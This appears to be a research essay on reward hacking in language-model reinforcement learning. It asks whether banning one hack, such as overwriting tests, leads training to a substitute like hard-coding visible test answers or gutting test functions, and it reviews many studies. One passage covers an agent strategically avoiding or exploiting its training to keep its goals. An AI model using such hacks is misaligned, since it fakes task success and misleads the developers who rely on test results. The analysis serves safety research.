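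You can also read the formula as a planner's scoring rule with a penalty for unlikely outputs. Because ln p(y) + r(y)/b equals 1/b times [r(y) − b ln(1/p(y))], the policy ranks outputs by their reward minus b times ln(1/p(y)), which measures how unlikely each output was to begin with. In the example, ln(1/p) is 0.1 for an honest attempt, 4.6 for B and 13.8 for C. At b = 0.1, C's penalty of 1.38 exceeds its reward of 0.99. At b = 0.02, the penalty is only 0.28, and C ranks first. Unlike a planner, which picks a single option, the best policy still spreads its probability over the options, but the spread narrows as b falls.

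### What a ban does to the best policy

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that Z cancels when you compare two outputs:

q(y₁)/q(y₂) = p(y₁)/p(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/b).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on any third output. If developers penalize A and leave the other rewards unchanged, the odds among the other outputs stay the same. Those outputs gain the probability taken from A in proportion to the probability each already had.

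At b = 0.1, for example, the best policy before the ban overwrites the tests 43% of the time, makes an honest attempt 35% of the time and uses B 21% of the time. After the ban, the best policy makes an honest attempt 62% of the time and uses B 38% of the time. Both shares grow by the same factor, about 1.76, regardless of B's similarity to A or the developers' preference for honest work. The ban reduces total hacking from 64% to 38% but makes B more common.

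With a weaker penalty, the same ban achieves very little. At b = 0.05, the best policy overwrites the tests 97% of the time and uses B 2.4% of the time before the ban. After the ban, it uses B 94% of the time. In terms of results, this is a switch to the nearest unblocked strategy, and anyone who saw only these figures would probably describe it that way. But B was already 33 times as likely as an honest attempt before the ban, which was hard to see because the policy almost always chose A.

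The table shows the best policy after the ban for several values of b:

| Penalty strength b | Honest | B | C | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 1.5% | 0.0002% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 62.0% | 37.6% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 2.8% | 94.1% | 3.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.02 | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.5% | under 0.01% |
| Planner (no penalty) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At b = 1, training hardly changes the policy, which still overwrites the tests 0.03% of the time despite the ban, compared with 0.1% for the base model. As b falls, the best policy shifts first to a fairly familiar hack with a fairly high reward, and then to the obscure hack that a planner would have picked immediately.

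Each switch happens where two options are equally likely, which is when the difference in their rewards equals b times the difference in the logarithms of their base probabilities. The switch from honest attempts to B is therefore at b = 0.089, and the switch from B to C is at b = 0.031. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a simulation with two good options, one of which had a lower reward but a higher probability in the base model. The rule predicted a switch at about 0.132, and the preferred option changed as they lowered b from 0.15 to 0.10.

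If B and C earned exactly the same reward, B would stay 10,000 times as likely as C at every value of b above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues stress this case because tasks with automatic checks often give every correct answer a reward of 1. Even a small difference in reward between a rare trick and the common ones can matter a lot.

A KL penalty therefore acts a little like Arbital's recommendation that an AI choose from a list of approved strategies, instead of being allowed anything that isn't on a list of forbidden ones. Outputs that the base model never produces keep zero probability however well they score, and rare ones are penalised more. But the penalty favours behaviour that is common in the base model, whether or not it is safe. In the example, special-casing the tests is a hack, yet it is 10,000 times as common as C.

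### How strong the penalty is in practice

By these standards, developers often use very weak penalties. GX-Chen and colleagues describe b = 0.001 as common. At that strength, if two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy but their rewards differ by 0.1, the best policy makes the higher-reward output about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. In the coding example, the best policy would be indistinguishable from the planner.

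Many developers now use no penalty. In *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models, Lambert describes how practice has changed. The first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models adjusted b automatically to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the base model. Later developers mostly used a small fixed value, and recent recipes for tool-using agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave the penalty out. When Lambert and his colleagues trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set b to zero.

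Part of Lambert's explanation is that policies are much less likely to exploit automatic checks than to exploit reward models trained on human preferences. That may be true on average, but it offers little reassurance when the policy can overwrite the check.

So the ideal result of current training looks a lot like the planner in the original argument, but real runs don't reach it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the usual algorithms only approximate the objective that the formula solves. The formula also assumes that the network can represent any set of probabilities. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the network can't represent the ideal policy and b is small enough, any advantage in success rate outweighs closeness to the base model, so training tends towards policies that succeed by repeating a narrow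 range of answers. This suggests that the tendency to stay close, which Shenfeld and colleagues proved under more idealized conditions, may be weaker in real networks.

The largest gap between the optimum and a real run comes from sampling. At b = 0.02, the best policy produces C almost every time, but the base model produces C only once in a million attempts. A run that sampled 100,000 programs at that rate would most likely never produce C. Without C, the best policy at the same b produces B almost every time.

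## Which substitutes training can discover

The argument's two doubtful premises are that a policy will find a substitute and that it will then adopt it. Whether they hold depends on how often the policy tries the substitute and how quickly training reinforces those tries.

### How a behaviour spreads

The simplest model of this process is the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, use it as the basis for a training algorithm. Write p for the probability of a behaviour, r for its reward and m for the policy's average reward. Then

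dp/dt = p (r − m).

A behaviour that earns more reward than average becomes more common during training, at a rate proportional to how common it already is. So training never reinforces a behaviour that the policy never tries, even one that would earn the maximum reward.

Solving the equation shows that each behaviour's share at time t is proportional to its starting share times exp(rt), where r is its reward and the learning rate sets the unit of time. The average reward cancels when one share is divided by another, so the odds between two behaviours change at a rate set by the difference in their rewards. In the coding example, if developers have banned A (overwriting the tests), B (special-casing the visible tests) gets a reward of 0.7 and an honest attempt gets 0.3. With no KL penalty, the odds of B over honesty therefore grow as exp(0.4t), starting at 1 to 90 and becoming even at about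 t = 11. If B had been ten times rarer at the start, the odds would have become even only about 6 units later. A substitute that gets more reward than honest work therefore eventually becomes more common than honest work, as long as the policy keeps sampling it.

By the same calculation, C overtakes B at about t = 32. The policy at time t is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty of strength 1/t, so a long training run favours the same options as a weak penalty.

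Real training methods follow this equation only roughly. An idealized version of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, follows it in the limit of very small steps, according to *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021). But Hennes and colleagues point out that the plain policy gradient includes an extra factor of p, which makes rare behaviours rise more slowly. Under the plain method, honest attempts therefore grow faster than B until failures become rare, and B takes over much later than t = 11.

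*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that is a mixture of fixed behaviours. It proves that under the plain policy gradient, the probability of every behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward falls to zero. If two behaviours tie for the maximum, the one that was more common at the start increases its lead.

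They also demonstrated the effect in a small language model. They trained it to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model became Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same under both labels. The rewards had mostly changed which of its existing behaviours the model used.

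### The odds of trying a substitute

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained models to write code, sampling 256 programs at each of 200 training steps, or 51,200 per run. If the base model in the example wrote all of them, A would appear about 51 times and B about 512 times. C would have about a 5% chance of appearing even once.

These figures assume the probabilities stay fixed, but the probability of an untried behaviour usually falls. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a simplified policy. When the rewards in a batch are positive on balance, the update pushes down the probability of every behaviour missing from the batch, including those that would have earned full reward, and when the rewards are negative on balance, it pushes them all up. A penalty can therefore make an untried substitute more likely, but the push doesn't depend on what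 the substitute would earn.

The number of samples per prompt matters too. Many developers now use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers score the same, the group has no effect. Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often a group has some effect but misses a particular rare kind of success. If a fraction s of answers succeed, a fraction u succeed in the rare way, and the group has N answers, the probability is

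(1 − u)ᴺ − (s − u)ᴺ − (1 − s)ᴺ.

Suppose 30% of programs earn the reward, including 1% that use a rare trick. The probability that a group of sampled programs contains both successes and failures, but no use of the trick, is 41% for groups of 2, 87% for groups of 8, 53% for groups of 64 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often have no effect because all their programs earn the same reward, and very large ones usually include the trick. Medium-sized groups are therefore the most likely to strengthen familiar successes at the expense of rare ones. Plyusov and colleagues see this as a problem because training loses rare correct solutions, but it should also lose rare hacks.

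There is some evidence that reinforcement learning seldom finds anything very new. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released reasoning models with the models they were trained from, giving each model eight attempts at each physics or mathematics problem. Yang took the gain on problems the original model always got wrong and subtracted the loss on problems the trained model always got wrong. This net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets. Most of the trained models' improvement came from finishing within the length limit and being right more reliably. But the study tested honest skills in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Yang notes that other researchers report larger gains from prolonged training.

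Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied hacks directly, in 325 training runs on programming problems with two small Qwen models. One set-up let the model write its own test function, which resembles A. The other showed it some of the tests, so that it could hard-code the answers, which resembles B. They recorded the onset of hacking, meaning the first step at which at least half the samples were hacks, and found that:

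- More attempts per prompt can bring the onset forward. This is what you'd expect if discovery is the bottleneck, since a hack with a 1% rate appears in 15% of groups of 16 but 47% of groups of 64.
- The initial hacking rate does not determine the onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point.
- Training on easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until the end, when correct programs are too rare to compete with a hack.
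- Among programs that passed only the visible tests, ordinary mistakes were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding still came to dominate, presumably because it passes those tests more reliably.

The replicator equation helps explain why the initial rate is a poor guide. The time B takes to catch up is the logarithm of its starting disadvantage, divided by the difference in reward. If honest attempts earned a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.3, B would catch up at t = 45 instead of t = 11. Doubling the reward for honest attempts therefore delays B about six times as much as making B ten times rarer initially.

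Counting samples also underestimates what agents can discover when they can explore within a single attempt. Such an agent may find by trial and error a trick that it would almost never write on its first try. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three frontier models played long series of games with memory of earlier games. They often needed several games to find a hack, but once they had used it they almost always used it again, even though their weights didn't change. So the one-in-a-million figure for C is most realistic for tasks where the model gives a single short answer.

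### What changes when developers ban A

Now suppose developers let the run continue until t = 20 before noticing that the policy is overwriting tests, and then change A's reward from 1 to −1. The table shows each option's share at that moment and how far its reward is above or below the average. It leaves out failures, which have almost disappeared, and C, which the run probably never sampled.

| Option | Share | Reward minus average, before the ban | Reward minus average, after the ban |
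|---|---|---|---|
| A: overwrite the tests | 97.5% | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| B: special-case the visible tests | 2.4% | −0.29 | +1.66 |
| Honest attempt | 0.07% | −0.69 | +1.26 |

Before the ban, the average reward is 0.99. B earns 0.7, which is below average, so training discourages it. The ban lowers the average to −0.96. B still earns 0.7, which is now far above average, so training encourages it.

After the ban, training also begins to encourage honest attempts instead of discouraging them, but by then B is 33 times as common. According to the replicator equation, the honest share rises from 0.07% to a peak of about 0.7%, then falls once the growth of B has pushed the average reward above 0.3.

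As in the KL calculation, banning A doesn't change the odds of B over honesty, so B overtakes honest attempts at t = 11 whether or not developers ban A. Without a ban, A already makes up more than half of the programs at t = 11 and goes on to replace nearly everything else. But if developers ban A at the start, most programs are honest until t = 11, so the developers have a better chance of noticing B while it is still uncommon.

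Sampling makes a late ban less effective. At this stage, about two-thirds of groups of 16 contain nothing but A. Every program in such a group gets −1, so none is above average and the group has no effect on the policy. Only the other groups change it, and the alternative to A in those is nearly always B.

The extra factor of p in the plain policy gradient makes this worse. After the late ban, the gradient pushes B up about 44 times as hard as honest attempts, whereas after an early ban it pushes honest attempts up harder.

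It also makes the policy slow to change. Hennes and colleagues show this with a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins by matching the other. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. An algorithm that follows the replicator equation starts to favour tails about 80% of the way through the game. The plain policy gradient reacts more slowly, because tails is by then very unlikely and the extra factor of p shrinks each update towards it. When they added a third choice that always loses, the policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game.

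### A hack that failed and came back

Wu and Tang observed a real sequence of this kind. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, but no prompt suggested doing so. The KL penalty was only 0.001.

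Training went through three phases:

1. For about the first ten steps, many of the programs rewrote the test function. Most of these attempts failed, because the new function still contained real checks and the model's own solution couldn't pass them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded, because the problems were too hard for them.
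3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the test function, but now they replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. This soon dominated.

Both models went through the same phases with each of five random seeds. By the end of training, Phi hacked 99.9% of test problems and Llama 78.9% when they had access to the test function. When Wu and Tang removed that access, Phi solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without access.

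Whether hacking returned depended on how much reward the models could get honestly. On easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them and never went back to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, still did. Wu and Tang then manipulated the honest reward directly by limiting how many correct programs could count towards each update, from 50 down to 10. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and made hacking return sooner. Because they changed only the honest reward, this is strong evidence that its scarcity causes the return.

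This is the closest of these studies to the nearest unblocked strategy argument. The second hack changed the same function as the first and served the same purpose, and it differed mainly in removing the checks that had made the first one fail. However, failure closed the first route, not a penalty. In the replicator equation this makes little difference, because a behaviour declines if it earns less than average for any reason. In practice it could matter a lot. A penalty on every rewrite of the test function would have covered the second hack as well as the first, whereas the failures affected only rewrites with real checks in them. (Wu and Tang did go on to test penalties, the best of which reduced hacking to 25% in Phi and 15% in Llama.)

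It is also unclear whether the models discovered the second hack during the honest phase. Wu and Tang suggest that trying to solve the problems taught the models what a passing output looks like, which helped them write better hacks. But a few of the early rewrites may already have used print statements. Those would have received the full 3.5 points, so training would have made them more common and the failing versions rarer. Counting the rewrites that used print statements in the first ten steps would help decide between these explanations.

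### Whether honest work improves in time

The replicator calculation holds the reward for honest work fixed, but a model usually gets better at programming with practice. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when an honest behaviour improves while competing with a dishonest one.

In one of the paper's tasks, a model has to decide whether a Python function is correct. If the model says the function is buggy, it has to give an input on which the function fails, and it earns a reward only if the input works. If it says the function is correct, it always earns a reward, even when it is bluffing. The simplest prediction is that the model stays honest if looking for a bug earns more reward on average than bluffing. The experiments covered seven conditions across code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no run in which searching had the higher average reward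 ended with the model nearly always bluffing.

Some runs just below the threshold also stayed honest. To find out why, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the normal reward with a lottery, which rewarded honest answers at random at the model's initial success rate. Honest answers received the same average reward under both at the start, but only the normal reward increased as the model improved. In a logic task where honesty initially received 95% as much reward as bluffing, honesty fell at first in all four runs with the normal reward and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four runs with the lottery ended in bluffing.

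Improvement can't make up for a large gap. On harder logic puzzles, when honesty earned 92% of the reward for bluffing, none of the three runs with the normal reward recovered fully, though they stayed much more honest than the lottery runs. The order of training helped. When Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded honest answers generously and then cut that reward once the model had improved, the model was still at least 67% honest at the same 92% ratio in all three runs.

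The same competition should occur after a ban. If honest programs start to earn more reward than B before B displaces them, the policy can end up honest even though the ban didn't cover B. If B spreads too fast, the policy stops writing honest programs and so can't get better at them. But practice may also improve the hack, as it perhaps did for Wu and Tang's models.

### When the untried behaviour is the intended one

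Limited exploration protects developers from hacks that the policy never tries, but it can also prevent the policy from finding the behavior they want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained four Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of simple grid games. In one game, a boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps of a track, but it can also collect reward by moving back and forth over one tile. All the models learned to move back and forth. According to Çağatan and Zhao, the models never sampled a policy of completing laps, so training could not reinforce it.

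Çağatan and Zhao tried to fix this by encouraging exploration:

- **Prompts.** They told a model to consider unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. They tested this in another game, where a short cut crosses a tile that is penalized only when a supervisor is present. The model explored more at first, but it settled on the short cut once it had found it.
- **Entropy bonuses.** An entropy bonus is extra reward for spreading probability over more options. A small bonus made no difference to the hacks. One ten times as large made the models produce incoherent text.

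They think the bonus failed because it encourages variation in individual tokens, whereas completing a lap requires sticking to a different plan for many moves. Giving the models a longer history and more detailed feedback on each step didn't help either.

Nobody banned the back-and-forth trick in these runs, so they don't show what the models would have done after a ban. But a ban alone would not have given the models any practice at laps, and the next behaviour to spread would have been whatever else they happened to try that earned reward. The result also depends on the model. Without any training on the game or any description of its goal, a much larger Qwen reasoning model completed laps, while GPT-5-mini got stuck in the back-and-forth loop.

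In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) compared a policy gradient agent, A2C, with six planners in four games they had designed to lure players towards poor strategies. A2C learned from five million frames of play. The planners could simulate the results of their moves but had only 40 milliseconds to choose each one. The table gives average scores, using the largest level of the first game.

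| Game | Trap | A2C | Best planner | Worst planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins | A path with a few coins nearby closes off one with more | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Invest | Investing costs points now and pays later | 69.6 | 190.1 | 1.0 |
| Flower | Flowers gain value if the player waits | 228.9 | 605.0 | 6.8 |
| WaferThinMints | The tenth mint kills the player | −6.2 | 8.8 | −5.2 |

In every game, at least one planner beat A2C, but in most games another planner did worse than A2C. Bontrager and colleagues say this compares apples and oranges, because the planners had a simulator and A2C had training. The comparison is still useful because the coding example assumes an ideal planner that knows every reward in advance. A real planner also has to choose which options to examine, and may miss the best one.

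The Invest game shows how a penalty can end exploration too early. At first A2C moved at random, invested with all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. Each investment immediately took away points, so it learned to avoid the bankers one after another, and its score fell. It eventually learned to invest again with the banker who gave points back soonest, but it never went back to the other two, although one of them offered a better return.

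### Raspberries and blueberries

In these experiments, the policy missed better options by accident. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued that a policy could also miss them because of goals it has already learned. In his post *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that trained agents will not generally adopt reward itself as a goal. In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of an agent that has learned to seek raspberries because each one earned it a reward of 1. Its new task contains a maze with a blueberry worth 100, and the question is whether training must turn it into a blueberry seeker.

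Turner argues that training need not make the agent seek blueberries, because the agent's own choices determine what it trains on. If it never enters the maze, it never gets the reward of 100, and no update pushes it towards blueberries. An agent that understood its own training might even stay out on purpose, because it could predict that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future and so collect fewer raspberries.

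One critic replied that this combines two incompatible assumptions. If the agent can predict how a reward would change it, it can also predict the reward, and a sensible agent with that foresight would get the blueberry. The critic expected EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model of its environment, to do this. A defender of Turner's example answered that such an agent still chooses by its own learned estimate of value, which might rank raspberries higher whatever the reward is. The critic accepted that this could happen in principle but saw no reason to expect it often, since training keeps correcting those estimates.

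The agent might also eat the blueberry to protect its interest in raspberries, if it expects training to change an agent that passes up reward and leave alone one that collects it. Whether this would work depends on whether the reward strengthens "get blueberries" or "get blueberries for now, for the sake of raspberries later".

A commenter in the discussion of *when is reward ever the optimization target* points out that Turner has since limited his claim to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO. The simplest version of his example holds for those methods, and it doesn't require the policy to have foresight. If the policy enters the maze once in a million attempts, a run of 51,200 attempts has about a 5% chance of finding the blueberry, whether the reward for it is 100 or 100,000.

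Once a hack is banned, the dispute matters most when the policy can predict how much reward a substitute would get. A policy that can't predict this is unlikely to learn a trick it almost never tries. If the critic is right, a policy that can would go straight to the highest-reward trick it could think of, and the low odds of finding C by chance would offer much less protection.

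## What pretraining adds to the search

In the coding example, the base model special-cases the visible tests (B) once in a hundred attempts and uses the rare trick (C) once in a million. In a real language model, starting probabilities like these come mostly from pretraining.

Suppose a trick takes 20 tokens of code. A policy that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write that code once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, so training could never reinforce it. A language model's chance of writing the code is the product of the probabilities it gives the 20 tokens. If each has a probability of 0.8, the model writes the code about once in 87 attempts, which is close to the rate for B. If each has a probability of 0.5, it writes the code about once in a million attempts, as for C. So a modest difference in how predictable the tokens are can determine whether training finds a trick almost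 immediately or probably never.

Many reward hacks are predictable because people already use them and write about them. Programmers disable failing tests, write functions that return a fixed value, and complain online about colleagues who do either. Deng and colleagues recorded a program that was supposed to count the ways of colouring a grid of any size, but it returned the correct count for three particular grids and zero for nearly everything else.

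The probabilities of different tricks also tend to rise and fall together, because they all depend on the preceding text. A programmer who only wants to get past the tests might delete a check, hard-code an answer or replace the program that runs the tests. If a prompt or an earlier round of fine-tuning makes the model write more like that programmer, all three tricks become more likely. If developers then ban one of them, the other two start out more likely than they would have been otherwise.

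But pretraining also helps honest work. Most published code is a real attempt to solve a problem, so a language model usually makes a real attempt too, and a good model often succeeds. Pretraining helps much less with a trick that exploits a quirk in one company's training set-up, because nobody has written about it.

This suggests that after a ban, familiar substitutes should become more common if they earn more reward than honest work, unless the penalty also teaches the policy a general aversion to cheating. The policy should not find unfamiliar substitutes until training has moved it far from the base model.

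### How rare a hack can be

The most direct test of how starting probability matters is Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company, which offers hosted training for AI models, had a small chat model, Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded those that contained a particular word. It repeated the experiment with six words, and each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

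| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe, and that rare hacks are merely slow, goes somewhat beyond the data. All the starting rates are multiples of 1 in 640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared just once in a sample of 640 stories. C is about 1,600 times rarer than 1 in 640. A word that rare would have about a 1.3% chance of appearing in a run of 12,800 stories.

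Sampling would also lead you to expect the slowdown at low rates. At its starting rate, "midnight" appears about twice in each batch, but about four in five batches contain no "Tuesday" and so can't reinforce it.

In other runs, the hidden word was "silver" and the model also earned reward for following up to nine rules, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. "Silver" took over fastest, in 38 steps, when the model earned the honest reward only by following every rule, which it almost never did. It took 77 steps when there were seven rules and the model got partial credit for following some of them. Prime Intellect also added a rule against words containing the letter "v". The hack then spread more readily, even though "silver" breaks that rule. The rule also excluded many ordinary words, which made the honest reward harder to earn but left the hidden reward in place.

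Instructions in the prompt could backfire too. When a system message told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, use of "silver" began rising sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without the message. In a model three times the size, the figures were 53 and 66. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes related words more likely, and that small models respond more to the topic than to the words "do not". It gives only one figure for each condition, so the difference could be partly due to chance. But if the explanation is right, a prohibition that names a category can make unlisted members of that category more likely.

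### Hacks that arrive with the fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers from a stronger one before they start reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how models can learn hacks at this stage. Its task is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives a file with the problem and another with the test that checks the answer. It can solve the problem, or cheat by changing the numbers or the target in the problem file or by making the test accept any answer.

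When they applied reinforcement learning directly to eight chat models, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game.

They then tried fine-tuning the resistant models before reinforcement learning, on 15,599 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had kept every answer that passed the test, as is common practice, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) in which o4-mini had cheated. After the fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But once reinforcement learning began, several started cheating within about 100 steps, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

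Khalifa and colleagues ran two checks on whether those few examples were responsible:

- **Removing them.** When they filtered out the hacks and repeated the whole process with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.
- **Varying the dose.** They fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Cheating started later at the lowest dose in all three. Llama 3.2-3B eventually reached about 80% at every dose, but Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest dose and at around half with the higher ones.

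This is strong evidence that a tendency too weak to show up in ordinary testing can determine what reinforcement learning produces.

The examples also determined which hack the models learned. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's answers, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's hacks altered the test file. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The two tricks earned the same reward, and both models could have used either.

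Suppose the developers of the 7B model banned changes to the test file. When Khalifa and colleagues sampled its answers with normal randomness, about one hack in 2,500 (roughly one answer in 3,000) changed the target instead of the test file. A training run of this kind samples at least 15,000 answers, so it would probably find this substitute a few times. Whether the substitute would then spread is unknown, because the penalties they tested covered both files.

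Training on the game also made other familiar tricks more common. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the models couldn't win by changing a target number, but they could hard-code the answers to visible tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before training to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning, so most of that model's increase came from reinforcement learning. These figures rely on another model's labels for cheating, which agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

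### Knowing a trick and using it

A model may know a trick and still hardly ever use it. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to train models to hack that mostly failed, it seems for this reason. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and there is also a secure checker for comparison. The exploits range from trivial ones, such as inserting a particular comment, to ones that are hard even for strong open models, such as changing the inputs the checker will later use to calculate the expected answers. The problem descriptions contain disguised hints, so a model could in principle work out every exploit.

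The researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried many variations, including feedback on first attempts and different mixtures of exploits, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' scores grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many of the programs that only the flawed checker accepted were honest attempts with bugs.

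They then fine-tuned larger models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

The two models were therefore about equally good at finding the new exploits, but GPT-OSS used them at least five times as often without being asked. Training reinforces only the exploits a model tries, so the number it can list or demonstrate when asked may be much higher than the number of substitutes it will find in training.

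The GPT-OSS result also shows that fine-tuning on some exploits can make others more likely. The models could already find most of the other exploits when asked. One of the few exceptions involved replacing a mock function, which both models managed only after fine-tuning.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen learned so slowly from reinforcement learning because it tends not to carry hacking over to new problems. That is plausible, but the reinforcement learning used smaller Qwen models, and EleutherAI had not yet run the same training on GPT-OSS.

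### Letting the policy move further

If a policy can reach unfamiliar behaviour only after moving away from its starting point, a strong KL penalty should prevent that behaviour. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*. They rewarded models for the format of their answers and accepted either reasoning followed by an answer or an answer alone. The models learned to drop the reasoning, even though this often made them less accurate. On grade-school maths, Gemma-3 12B scored 86% with this reward and 95% when the reward required it to reason first.

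With a KL penalty of b = 0.1, the policy reached the short, high-reward format. With a stronger penalty of b = 0.3, it stayed closer to its starting point and earned less reward. In a separate, longer run, the KL divergence jumped around step 600, and then the reward rose sharply and the answers became much shorter.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a policy needs freedom to move away from its starting model to discover a shortcut, but their results also fit a simpler explanation. Under the KL formula, a stronger penalty makes unusual behaviour less worthwhile, so the policy trained with the stronger penalty might have avoided the short format even if it had already tried it many times. Counting how often that policy produced the short format would help to distinguish the two explanations. Both penalties are far stronger than the common value of 0.001, although differences in reward size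 make the comparison rough.

A related experiment offered three formats of increasing complexity, with equal rewards and no overlap between them. Every run converged on the simplest, and the reward for the other two never rose. Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to a preference for whatever is easiest to learn. But the models presumably already produced the simplest format most often, and the replicator equation predicts that when rewards are equal, the most common behaviour remains the most common.

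### Whether reinforcement learning adds new behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, developers could find most of the likely substitutes for a blocked strategy in advance by sampling the base model many times. The research mostly covers honest work in mathematics and programming, but the same training process also produces hacks.

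Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for amplification in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models were also reasonably likely to produce the solutions that the trained models found. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend what it could solve.

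With so many attempts at a maths problem, a model could reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They found a similar pattern in programming, where guessing is much harder because a program has to pass all the tests.

Later work mostly supports them. The 2026 paper *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looked at 29 school maths problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and reports that the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and found that just 3.5% of these apparent gains held up on resampling or reading. In Yang's own training run, reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model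 had sampled a success on it.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a broad family of reinforcement learning algorithms can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so in practice progress depends on whether training draws enough samples to include a correct answer.

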